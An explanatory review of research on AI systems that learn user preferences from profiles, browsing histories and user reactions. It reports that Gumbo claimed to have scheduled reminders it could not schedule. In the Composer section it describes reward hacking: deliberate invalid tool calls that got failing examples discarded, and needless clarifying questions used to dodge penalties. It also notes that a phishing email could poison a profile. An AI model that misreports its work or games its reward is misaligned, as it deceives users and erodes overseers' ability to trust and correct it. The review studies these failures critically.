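Five people used Gumbo for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first day. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another 21% were broadly right but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For instance, it reported that it had scheduled reminders for one person, though it could not schedule any.

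The best suggestions combined details from several sources. Gumbo planned one participant's move using their budget, moving date and conversations with a roommate. Another participant's profile recorded that they enjoyed planning trips, and Gumbo offered only a few ideas for their honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary. A household robot that counts every action it saves the user as a benefit would miss that people enjoy doing some tasks themselves.

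Participants judged 79% of the propositions in this trial to be accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have produced a better score, 0.25, so it is too generous to call the confidence levels calibrated, as the paper does. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of those acquaintances, which the researchers considered necessary because the system requires so much trust.

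### How the profile filters private material

The audit step in a GUM uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a patient expects their doctor, but not their employer, to know their diagnosis. When someone types a bank password, the system retrieves stored information about their habits, such as that they discuss money only with their spouse. A model then identifies what kind of information the password is, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and determines whether to block it.

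In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as violating their privacy. One person was surprised to see friends named. Another flagged three propositions, including one based on a phishing email, which the system had taken as evidence of the user's own interests. A stranger can therefore change someone's profile by sending them a message.

The audit also depends on the profile it is supposed to protect. In the Gumbo trial, the audit let a sensitive topic through because the participant had discussed it with other people. The participant wanted a stricter standard than their own behaviour implied, and a way to check the audit's decisions.

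Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping the profile and the models on the user's computer or private servers. In their studies, the main models ran on servers that only the research team could access. Gumbo could also send web searches and code to an outside model, but only if the user switched this on.

### Separating episodes from preferences

A profile that contains only general preferences cannot help someone find a particular page again. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that operate websites could use a browsing history both to infer general preferences and to find specific past visits. "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" is a request of the first kind, and "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday" is one of the second.

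The benchmark has 2,524 requests, 317 websites and 200 invented users. An AI agent created the users' histories by carrying out tasks on live websites, repeating each task with the same preference but a different goal. For example, a user who likes mysteries might open five to eight different mystery novels.

Yang and colleagues also built a memory system called PACMEM. It turns a history into two sets of written entries.

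1. A language model divides the history wherever the user seems to turn to a different activity.
2. PACMEM joins neighbouring segments that belong to the same goal. It does this automatically if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.75, on a scale where 1 is the highest, and leaves the other cases to the model. Each resulting episode gets an entry with a title, times, web addresses and the user's actions.
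3. PACMEM links any two episodes with a similarity above 0.5, and every group of linked episodes becomes a cluster. Two quite different episodes can end up in the same cluster if a third resembles both.
4. The model writes a preference entry for each cluster, describing a pattern such as a favourite website or the filters the user tends to choose.
5. For a new request, PACMEM finds the six most similar entries of each kind. The model scores them for relevance, and PACMEM adds up to three episodes and four preferences to the prompt.

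The next table shows the percentage of requests that agents completed using the language model Qwen3.6-27B. AWM and ReasoningBank are memory systems designed to help agents reuse what they learn from earlier tasks.

| Information available to the agent | Preference, one site | Preference, several sites | Past page, one site | Past pages, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
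| AWM | 28.0 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 17.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 13.7 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| PACMEM | 53.6 | 25.4 | 64.8 | 39.0 |
| The relevant raw sessions | 84.5 | 27.1 | 61.3 | 15.9 |

AWM and ReasoningBank often stored the procedure for a task without the user's preference. For example, after a user had repeatedly read blog articles in one category, the stored memories contained instructions for filtering the blog by category but not the name of the category.

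PACMEM did better than both, but its summaries can be less useful than the full sessions they replace. In the last row, the researchers picked out the relevant sessions and supplied them in full, and the agent completed 84.5% of the preference requests on a single site. This is an upper bound, because no real system would know in advance which sessions were relevant. For finding past pages, though, PACMEM's entries were more useful than the raw sessions, especially across several sites.

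The episodes also mattered for general preferences. PACMEM's overall success on preference requests was 42.5%, and it fell to 37.3% without the preference entries and to 36.0% without the episodes. Most of PACMEM's failures happened when the agent had adequate information but did not reach the right page.

### Why counting clicks is not enough

Counting works fairly well for predicting household routines, but it did poorly at identifying preferences in Yang and colleagues' browsing histories. Their test took whatever a user clicked most often as the preference, without asking an agent to visit any websites. For requests involving one site, this was correct only 6.9% of the time. The most frequent clicks were usually on search buttons, menus and cookie banners.

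Accuracy rose to 41.4% when the researchers supplied only the relevant sessions, and buttons and menus still caused most of the errors. When they also specified the type of preference, accuracy reached 86%. The type matters because one person can show several preferences on the same site. Someone choosing films may repeatedly select both "Mystery" and a rating above 6, and may click the rating filter more often. If they ask for a film in their usual genre, the program has to identify genre as the relevant type before it can count the right clicks.

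A language model given the whole history and no hints found the right preference 61.9% of the time. Its advantage over simple counting must come mostly from identifying what to count.

Counting did so well at the end partly because the benchmark gives each user a single, unchanging preference of each type. Someone who reads mysteries on holiday and history at home would not have one correct favourite genre. An old favourite could also keep the highest count long after the person had lost interest in it.

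### Notes from session to session

An assistant can also keep one set of notes about a person and rewrite it after every conversation. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 simulated users. Each user had three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as ending with a summary or explaining one step at a time. The users worked through 20 problems from each of five problem sets, with one problem per session. After each session, the assistant reread the conversation and updated its notes, which became part of its prompt for the next session.

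With the language model Llama-3.3-70B, the notes raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%, and users' corrections of the assistant's style fell from 2.98 to 1.96 per session. An assistant given the users' exact preferences from the start solved 46.3% of problems and needed 1.6 corrections per session.

The gain in problems solved depends heavily on the simulation. If an answer violates a preference, the simulated user refuses to learn anything from it and asks for a new version. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could often still use the information. The fall in corrections is more convincing, though the simulation also makes this easier to achieve, because its users always say explicitly what they want changed.

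The notes averaged about 216 tokens after 20 sessions, compared with almost 22,000 for the full conversations. The assistant also solved more medical questions with the notes (50.0%) than with the full history (44.1%) or no memory (45.8%). With the full history in its prompt, it often lost track of the conversation.

The quality of the notes matters. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did slightly worse with its own notes than without any. It improved only after reinforcement learning taught it to write better ones, and this training loses some of the simplicity of leaving the model unchanged.

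Nineteen people from a university then tried the assistant with and without notes, on coding tasks and on a mixture of writing, maths and coding. Each condition had three sessions. By the third session, coding conversations averaged 6.3 turns with notes and 10.1 without, while mixed-task conversations averaged 4.7 with notes and 7.1 without. Participants also thought the assistant followed their preferences better with notes, rating it 3.9 out of 5 for coding, up from 2.6 without notes, and 4.5 for mixed tasks, up from 2.7.

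Some participants said the assistant felt less personal when the type of task changed, and that repeating a preference still worked better than relying on the notes. The higher rating for mixed tasks is consistent with this, because those sessions used only broad preferences, while the coding sessions also included details such as how to write variable names. As in the test of CIPHER, the researchers assigned most of the preferences. Each person spent only about an hour and a half in the study, so it could not show whether the notes would still be accurate months later.

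### Adding numbers to the notes

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that combines written preferences with a numerical profile. A small model turns conversations into cards, each with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". The model finds nearly all the preferences, but only 38% of what it extracts is correct, so the system has to choose carefully which cards to use.

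The numerical profile consists of two vectors, or lists of 256 numbers. The long-term vector carries over from one session to the next. The short-term vector starts again at zero each session, and older signals in it gradually fade. VARS represents each card as a vector too, and ranks the cards by

score = relevance to the request + (user vector · card vector)

The user vector is a weighted sum of the two lists. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the user and card vectors and adds the results, so a card gets a bonus if its vector points in a similar direction to the user's.

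VARS learns from the user's next message. It counts words such as "thanks" as praise and words such as "incorrect" or "redo" as complaints. Praise moves the user vector towards the cards that VARS has just used, and a complaint moves it away from them. This method takes little compute, but it is crude, and could count a student's question about why a proof is incorrect as a complaint about the assistant.

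Hao and colleagues tested VARS on maths and coding problems in a version of the MultiSessionCollab test, with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each. A session timed out after ten turns without a solution.

| Method | Problems solved | Sessions timed out | Tokens written by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| Session notes | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
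| Full history | 52.4% | 31.4% | 214 |
| Cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |

VARS solved about as many problems as session notes did, with fewer timeouts and less typing. Hao and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but they used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.09 for timeouts, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

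The large difference between VARS and the same cards without vectors is hard to explain. After 60 sessions, the long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033. If the card vectors have a length of about 1, the long-term bonus is less than 0.01, so it can reorder only cards with almost equal scores. In a smaller test with a different language model, removing both user vectors raised the timeout rate only from 10.7% to 14.0%.

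### Reading, correcting and deleting a profile

The designs differ in how easily a person could find and fix a mistake.

| System | What it stores | What happens as entries age |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A written preference for every document | They keep their full weight |
| GUM | Propositions with confidence levels, reasons and evidence | The model revises them, and searches give older ones less weight |
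| PACMEM | Dated episodes and written preferences | The benchmark assumes that preferences never change |
| Session notes | One short set of notes | The model rewrites them after each session |
| VARS | Written cards and two user vectors | The short-term vector fades, but the long-term one never resets |

Short session notes are probably the easiest to check, because a user can read all of them in a minute. A GUM provides more explanation because it includes the reasoning behind each proposition, and Gumbo lets users edit, delete or add propositions. But not everyone enjoys reading the propositions. One participant felt validated when the profile mentioned their stress about unread messages, while another would have hidden every judgement of their abilities, even the true ones.

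Written entries can still be difficult to correct. After 200 emails, CIPHER has 200 entries, and the same mistake may appear in dozens of them. If someone deletes a proposition from a GUM but the evidence for it remains, the model could infer it again. In VARS, deleting a card would not undo its past influence on the user vector. The user could not find that influence by inspecting the vector, because the numbers have no individual meaning. The researchers found a very weak overall correlation, 0.04, between how similar two users' long-term vectors were and how much their preferences overlapped.

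A GUM fades old entries by multiplying each proposition's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days). With a decay score of 0.1, a proposition keeps about a quarter of its weight after a week and less than 1% after a month. That rate is reasonable for a current project but not for a lifelong allergy. The paper also uses the scale inconsistently, giving the lasting fact that someone is a PhD student a score of 1.0, which would make it fade fastest under the formula.

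Deleting old entries limits what can leak, but an assistant that deletes too much has to observe the person again. What the assistant stores also affects how much a leak would reveal. CIPHER keeps embeddings of past requests instead of their text, while PACMEM's episodes contain the addresses and times of the pages someone visited. Storing only PACMEM's preference entries would reveal less, but the agent would then struggle to find a specific page, such as a recipe the person viewed last Tuesday.

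*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had stored about a group of users. Only 7% of the entries contained what European data protection law calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and political opinions. But 54% of the participants had at least one such entry, and 35% had information about their health in memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI help page stating that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information proactively. The figures do not show how often ChatGPT departed from this policy, because they cover all stored memories, including any that users had asked it to save.

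## Training a model directly on user behaviour

A user profile changes only a model's prompt, whereas training on user behaviour changes the model's parameters, also called weights. Companies usually do this training for all users at once, so when one programmer rejects a suggestion, another may get slightly different suggestions the next day. Users don't have to put their preferences into words, and the preferences take up no space in the prompt. However, nobody can read what the model has learned, and one person's reaction has almost no effect on what that person sees next.

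### When a code editor should stay silent

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts their next action and may show it as a suggestion, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. The editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but its makers published their research under the old name.

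Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could predict what a programmer is about to do. One remedy is a separate filter that blocks suggestions it predicts the programmer won't accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain instead retrain the model that makes the suggestions, using user reactions from a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

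In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, then

expected reward of showing it = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Making no suggestion earns 0, so the model should make one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that wanted a different threshold, *t*, could set the reward at 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

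Gumbo, the assistant that offers help unasked, makes a similar calculation, but it uses the user's own profile to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. Tab's reward sets the same penalty for everyone, so a programmer who finds every wrong suggestion maddening gets the same 25% threshold as one who barely notices them.

### The policy gradient and on-policy data

The model doesn't know *p*. It learns when to speak through a policy gradient method, which tries actions partly at random and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The rule for changing the weights is

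direction of change = average of *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the model took, *R* is the reward it received, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the model more likely to repeat the action, and a negative reward makes it less likely to.

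Suppose that in one kind of situation the model shows a suggestion half the time, and a single weight controls how often it does so. By the formula, an accepted suggestion raises that weight by 0.375, a rejected one lowers it by 0.125, and showing no suggestion leaves it unchanged. If programmers accept 40% of the suggestions, the weight rises by an average of 0.075 per suggestion. If they accept 10%, it falls by an average of 0.075, and at 25% the average change is zero. Training therefore makes the model show suggestions more often when the acceptance rate is above 25% and less often when it is below, even though the model is never given the rate.

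The averages are correct only if the current model produced the suggestions. After an update, the old records show how people reacted to an earlier version. Training therefore needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. To get it, Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. If the model stops making suggestions altogether in some situation, these reactions provide no more evidence about that situation, even if programmers would now welcome a suggestion.

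The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with about a fifth fewer interruptions. This is an improvement if the suggestions programmers accept are useful to them. But the model was trained on something very close to the accept rate, so the higher rate is better evidence that the training worked than that programmers wrote better code.

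### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person supervising the agent, so they trained Composer on real users instead. Each cycle has four steps.

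1. People work with the current version, and the company collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. Software turns their responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, and if it has not become significantly worse, the company releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of interactions.

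In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and Cursor published no margins of error. Leaving an edit in the code is also weak evidence that the user approved of it.

Composer also found ways to score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call (tool calls are the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs). On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose, because the example was then discarded and brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

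In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made an unnecessary question score worse than an edit. Without intervention, the agent would have made fewer and fewer edits. Staff noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

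Both tricks use the same arithmetic as Tab, where making no suggestion earns a reward of 0 so that the model will make none when it is probably wrong. But an agent asked to fix a bug is supposed to try, so a way to avoid the penalty for failing becomes a loophole.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking more of a risk but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done won't put up with it. It is only harder to get away with if users' annoyance affects the reward, and in the first case the company was throwing away the examples that would have recorded that annoyance. Simulated tasks don't avoid the problem either. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and reports that creating tasks on this scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

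### Rewriting answers after a complaint

A chat assistant rarely gets a signal as clear as a user pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a dataset of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages repeated or refined a request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

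Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) is a framework with two versions. Both begin with a persona, a short user profile that a model writes from past conversations.

In the first version, the model reads the complaint and rewrites its unsatisfactory answer. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite marked as better. The second version also works when nobody has complained. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model given the persona scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. If the persona records that someone likes statistics, answers with statistics score higher.

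The researchers then train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and increases the margin

log[π(better) / π_frozen(better)] − log[π(worse) / π_frozen(worse)]

If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the margin rises from 0 to about 1.39. The model's input always includes the persona, so the model can learn that the same answer is better for one person and worse for another.

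Jin and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. A stronger model, o3, compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the Llama model won when it had a persona to read.

| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 29.2 | 31.3 |
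| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 54.6 | 40.4 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 62.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| Rewards based on the persona | 62.3 | 44.7 | 52.5 |

Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites, which raised the overall score by 16 points even when the model never saw what the user had objected to. Showing it the complaint added another 7.6 points. Using the persona in the rewards improved the fit to the user by about 8 points but instruction-following by only 2, as one would expect if the persona captured something personal.

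The method also depends heavily on a filter, which uses a reward model to discard rewrites that score lower than the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without the filter, the guided rewrites added only 2.5 points to the overall score. Much of the judgement about which complaints to trust therefore came from an existing reward model rather than from the users.

Another weakness of the data is that some complaints may not fit the answers they are attached to. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those with ones that Llama generated from the surrounding conversation, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output.

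Ten people also judged samples of the conversations and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 73% and 74% of the time. The requests came from WildChat users rather than the judges, so these results are better evidence of general quality than of whether the answers suited the people who had asked.

### Rating answers from users' reactions

Rewriting applies a complaint only to the answer that provoked it, whereas a reward model trained on many reactions can also score answers to new requests. Peng, Qi and colleagues built such a reward model in *WildReward* (2026), also from WildChat. In their sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive.

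A language model sorted the reactions into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, scored 1 to 4 in that order. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, although people also ask these when an answer was incomplete. Ambiguous reactions went into a fifth category. The researchers counted about 12,000 of these as positive because the user had praised a closely related answer within two turns, and dropped the rest. That left 186,000 examples.

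WildReward estimates the probability that a reaction will be above each level and adds the results:

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Scores for different requests are on one scale. Most reward models learn only which of two answers is better, so their scores for different requests may not be comparable.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a test designed to catch reward models that favour long or polished answers, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a more general test of reward models, it scored 86.0%, while several other models scored over 90%.

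User reactions to refusals were an unusually troublesome training signal. Users often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a naive system learns from this that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues corrected just 572 such labels. In a 4-billion-parameter version of their model, this raised accuracy at recognising justified refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. But when requests were harmless, accuracy at preferring helpful answers fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the correction replaced a bias against refusing with a milder bias towards refusing.

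The researchers then used WildReward to train a Llama model with DPO and, as with Tab, most of the gain depended on fresh data. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it kept generating new answers to score during training, but only to 58.6 when the answers came from a fixed set that the original model had generated in advance.

WildReward ignores most people who don't react, which is safer than counting their silence as dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that whether someone copies, shares or clicks "like" on an answer depends both on whether they like it and on whether they are moved to act. Suppose people like 80% of an assistant's code and 80% of its small talk, but copy 50% of the code they like and only 5% of the small talk they like. They will copy 40% of all the code and 4% of all the small talk.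 A model trained on the raw counts would score the small talk as disliked.

### Comparing a model's words before and after a complaint

Both of these methods turn a reaction into a pair or a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which skips that step. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's next message, so SDPO trains the model to behave as if it had already read that message.

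In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies that yes, water is wet, in a full sentence, and the user objects that they had said "YES or NO only". SDPO doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token and calculates

signal = log P(token | conversation, follow-up) − log P(token | conversation)

Both probabilities also take into account the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.8 before reading the objection and 0.9 after. The signal is +0.12, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. If the probability of the comma that follows drops from 0.6 to 0.03, its signal is −3.0, and training makes the model much less likely to carry on after "YES". This turns the user's objection into a separate correction for each token, without a second model to interpret it.

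If the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the two probabilities are nearly the same and almost nothing changes. But the researchers sometimes saw a weak positive signal in these cases, so a change of subject can count as mild approval.

They also relate the method to the Boltzmann choice model. If users choose their follow-ups according to that model, and the model being trained updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, then the signal equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a correction term. Because that term also varies with the answer, this result is more an interpretation of the method than a guarantee that it gives users what they want.

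Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback produced modest gains. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model compares answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With randomly selected conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell slightly. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts.

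All these conversations were with older ChatGPT models, so the data was off-policy. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) also tried SDPO on logged conversations, but with simulated feedback on each model's own answers. It barely raised one model's average score (49.2 to 49.6) and slightly lowered another's (49.8 to 48.7). So far, the evidence that SDPO improves a general assistant is fairly limited.

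Its results for individual users look much stronger. With one simulated user, who liked short, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model reversed its style too.

These simulated users gave more usable feedback than real users do. They were instructed to comment only on how well each answer matched their preferences, and in this experiment the model that played the user also judged the results. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones, where fully usable means relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. A real user might need many more than 50 conversations to teach a model the same preferences.

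### What one model for everyone loses

In Jin and colleagues' summaries of 5,000 WildChat users, about 50% preferred long, informative answers, 36% preferred concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. If a model must have one default length and every user's reaction counts equally, it will learn to give long answers, and more than a third of people will regularly get answers they find too long. More data would not help them, because it would only confirm that more people prefer long answers.

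In practice, training on users' reactions doesn't give every user equal weight. Someone who uses an assistant all day produces far more training data than someone who uses it once a week, and people who never complain produce hardly any.

A shared model can still treat people differently if its input distinguishes them. Tab's input includes the code a programmer has already written, so it can continue in that style. The input doesn't include how much the programmer minds being interrupted, so Tab relies on the average across users for that. RLHI addresses this problem by adding the user's persona to the input. WildReward scores the conversation and the answer without a persona, so it predicts how a typical user would react.

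Pooling data from many users also has advantages. With the amount of data held constant, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and WildReward also improved when its data came from ten times as many people. A variety of users seems to help a model learn what counts as a good answer, even if it doesn't help the model learn one person's taste.

Li and colleagues try to separate these two kinds of lesson with SLIFT, a system that splits each message into parts. A "fix" is something every valid answer to the request would need, such as a correct fact. A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy with cooking. The system learns nothing from other parts, such as a new request. In real conversations, one of their models classified 19% of the parts as fixes and 43% as specs. A system that changes its answers for everybody in response to every complaint will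 therefore mostly be adding optional refinements.

SLIFT freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each kind. The first adapter is trained on the fixes and writes the answer. The second takes the request and the answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. On the same tests where SDPO had hardly helped, SLIFT raised one model's average from 49.2 to 55.9 and the other's from 49.8 to 53.2. However, the second adapter has information only about the task, not the user. It can learn that beginners' physics questions often call for an analogy, but not that a particular user hates analogies.

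The most direct way to keep individual differences is to give each person their own weights, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments with single users, but the storage required grows with every user. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared their method with one that gives each person an adapter of 4.19 million numbers. At two bytes per number, adapters for a million users would take up about 8.4 terabytes.

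Sui and colleagues found that much of this is duplication. When they looked for patterns shared between separately trained adapters, 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Their system, LINEUP, therefore trains a shared set of components on many people. For a new user, it selects components using that person's history and the current request, then fits only eight numbers to the individual. It beat the private adapters and every other method tested on all 12 measures, which covered tasks such as predicting ratings. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach, but infers the user's code from a few interactions instead of fitting it by further training.

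The tests of LINEUP used tidy records of what each person had written or chosen for similar inputs. Clicks and complaints would be a much messier source for those eight numbers. Someone whose tastes are unlike those of the people in the original training set also may not fit any combination of the shared components, and adjusting only eight numbers can do little to correct the mismatch.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, rather than for individual users. That would suit a company with its own coding conventions, but if a programmer disagreed with her colleagues, the model would still reflect their preferences instead of hers.

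Personal weights are also easier to erase than preferences trained into a shared model, because a company can delete someone's adapter or their eight numbers.

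## How much behaviour is needed and how accurate the inferences are

Many of the systems described so far did well with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had written in advance. Testing how much a system can learn about real people is harder, because researchers need a long record of what someone did and a separate account of that person's preferences to check the system's conclusions against. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected both for JARVIS-Bench, a test presented in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*.

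### A month of daily logs

Forty-two people used a phone app for 28 to 44 days to record their meals, work, shopping, entertainment, exercise and sleep. They could add photographs, describe their mood and mark moments when they would have liked an assistant's help. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, each with four options. Zhang and colleagues then gave 54 language models varying amounts of information about each person and had them predict the person's answers. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

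| Information about the person | Average of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| Full log and persona | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| Full log, persona and summary of the survey answers | 61.7% | 73.2% |

The models beat random guessing even with no information, presumably because some answers are more common than others. The full log added 12.4 points on average, 10.6 of them from the first two weeks. A persona describing the person's background and how they saw themselves added another 3.5 points.

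Zhang and colleagues conclude that behaviour contributes much more than a persona (a description of the person). But they only tested the persona by adding it to the full behaviour log, so any information found in both was credited to the log. They didn't test the persona alone, and it might have done better than 3.5 points suggests.

The last row is an upper bound on accuracy, because the models received a summary of the survey answers they were trying to predict. The summary was deliberately vague and didn't name any question or option. Even with the summary, GPT-6 Astra, the best model in both the full-log and summary conditions, got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Some of that error may be because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

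### The invented half of the log

Only about half of the roughly 440 events in each person's log really happened. People forget to record things, so Zhang and colleagues used a language model to fill the gaps. The model first condensed the person's survey answers into the summary described above. It then chose which invented events would hint at which preferences, and wrote those events around the real ones. A preference might show up as a late dinner or a change in the order of errands.

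The invented events therefore contain clues to the answers the models later had to predict. Zhang and colleagues argue that these events make the evidence denser without creating it, and they tested this by removing the events. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.7% with no information, 38.1% with the real events alone and 49.1% with the full log. Across the four models in this test, the real events alone changed accuracy by between −4.4 and +4.9 points compared with no information.

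This only weakly supports their argument. Removing the invented events also halved the log, so part of the loss may be due to the shorter log. The check also left out the strongest models, which might learn more from the real events. Even so, 47.2% probably overestimates what these models could learn from a month of genuine records.

The sample is also small and unusual. Of the 70 people who enrolled, the study excluded 14 who logged too little, six who left the survey incomplete, and eight who did not confirm that the finished log felt like a plausible stretch of their own life. That last exclusion means the results leave out the people for whom the invented events worked worst. Three-quarters of the participants were in the United States, and 69% usually went to sleep in the hours the researchers call "deep night".

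### Tests with other kinds of history

Three other tests used quite different records. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public trades from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced AndroidIntent, a test based on phone records. The table gives the best result with a person's history and the corresponding result without it.

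| Test | Source of the histories | What counts as success | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptArena | A language model acting as ten invented people | Completing a web task in the way the person would want | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| BehaviorBench, final position | Real trades from 2,000 accounts | Naming the outcome the trader ended up backing | 53.1% | 73.2% |
| BehaviorBench, next trade | Real trades from 2,000 accounts | Predicting whether the trader would buy or sell | 52.9% | 75.4% |
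| AndroidIntent | Two months of real phone use by 91 people | Matching the steps the person took, with early mistakes costing more | 26.6 | 42.3 |

The scores are not comparable, because random guessing would predict about half of the trades correctly, while an agent is much less likely to complete a web task by luck.

In AdaptArena, a past session might show someone choosing driving directions. A later task is to find out how long it takes to get from one university to another, with no mode of travel specified. The agent's software retrieves two past sessions, a small language model writes down the preference they suggest, and a larger model carries out the task.

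The software found a relevant session 72% of the time, but the agents acted in line with the right preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. Two people who looked at a sample of the sessions identified the preference 86% of the time, so the evidence was clear enough for humans. When the researchers told the best agent the relevant preference, it completed 82.9% of the tasks. Much of the failure therefore came from interpreting the sessions. GPT-5 nano did this step, so a stronger model might raise the scores considerably.

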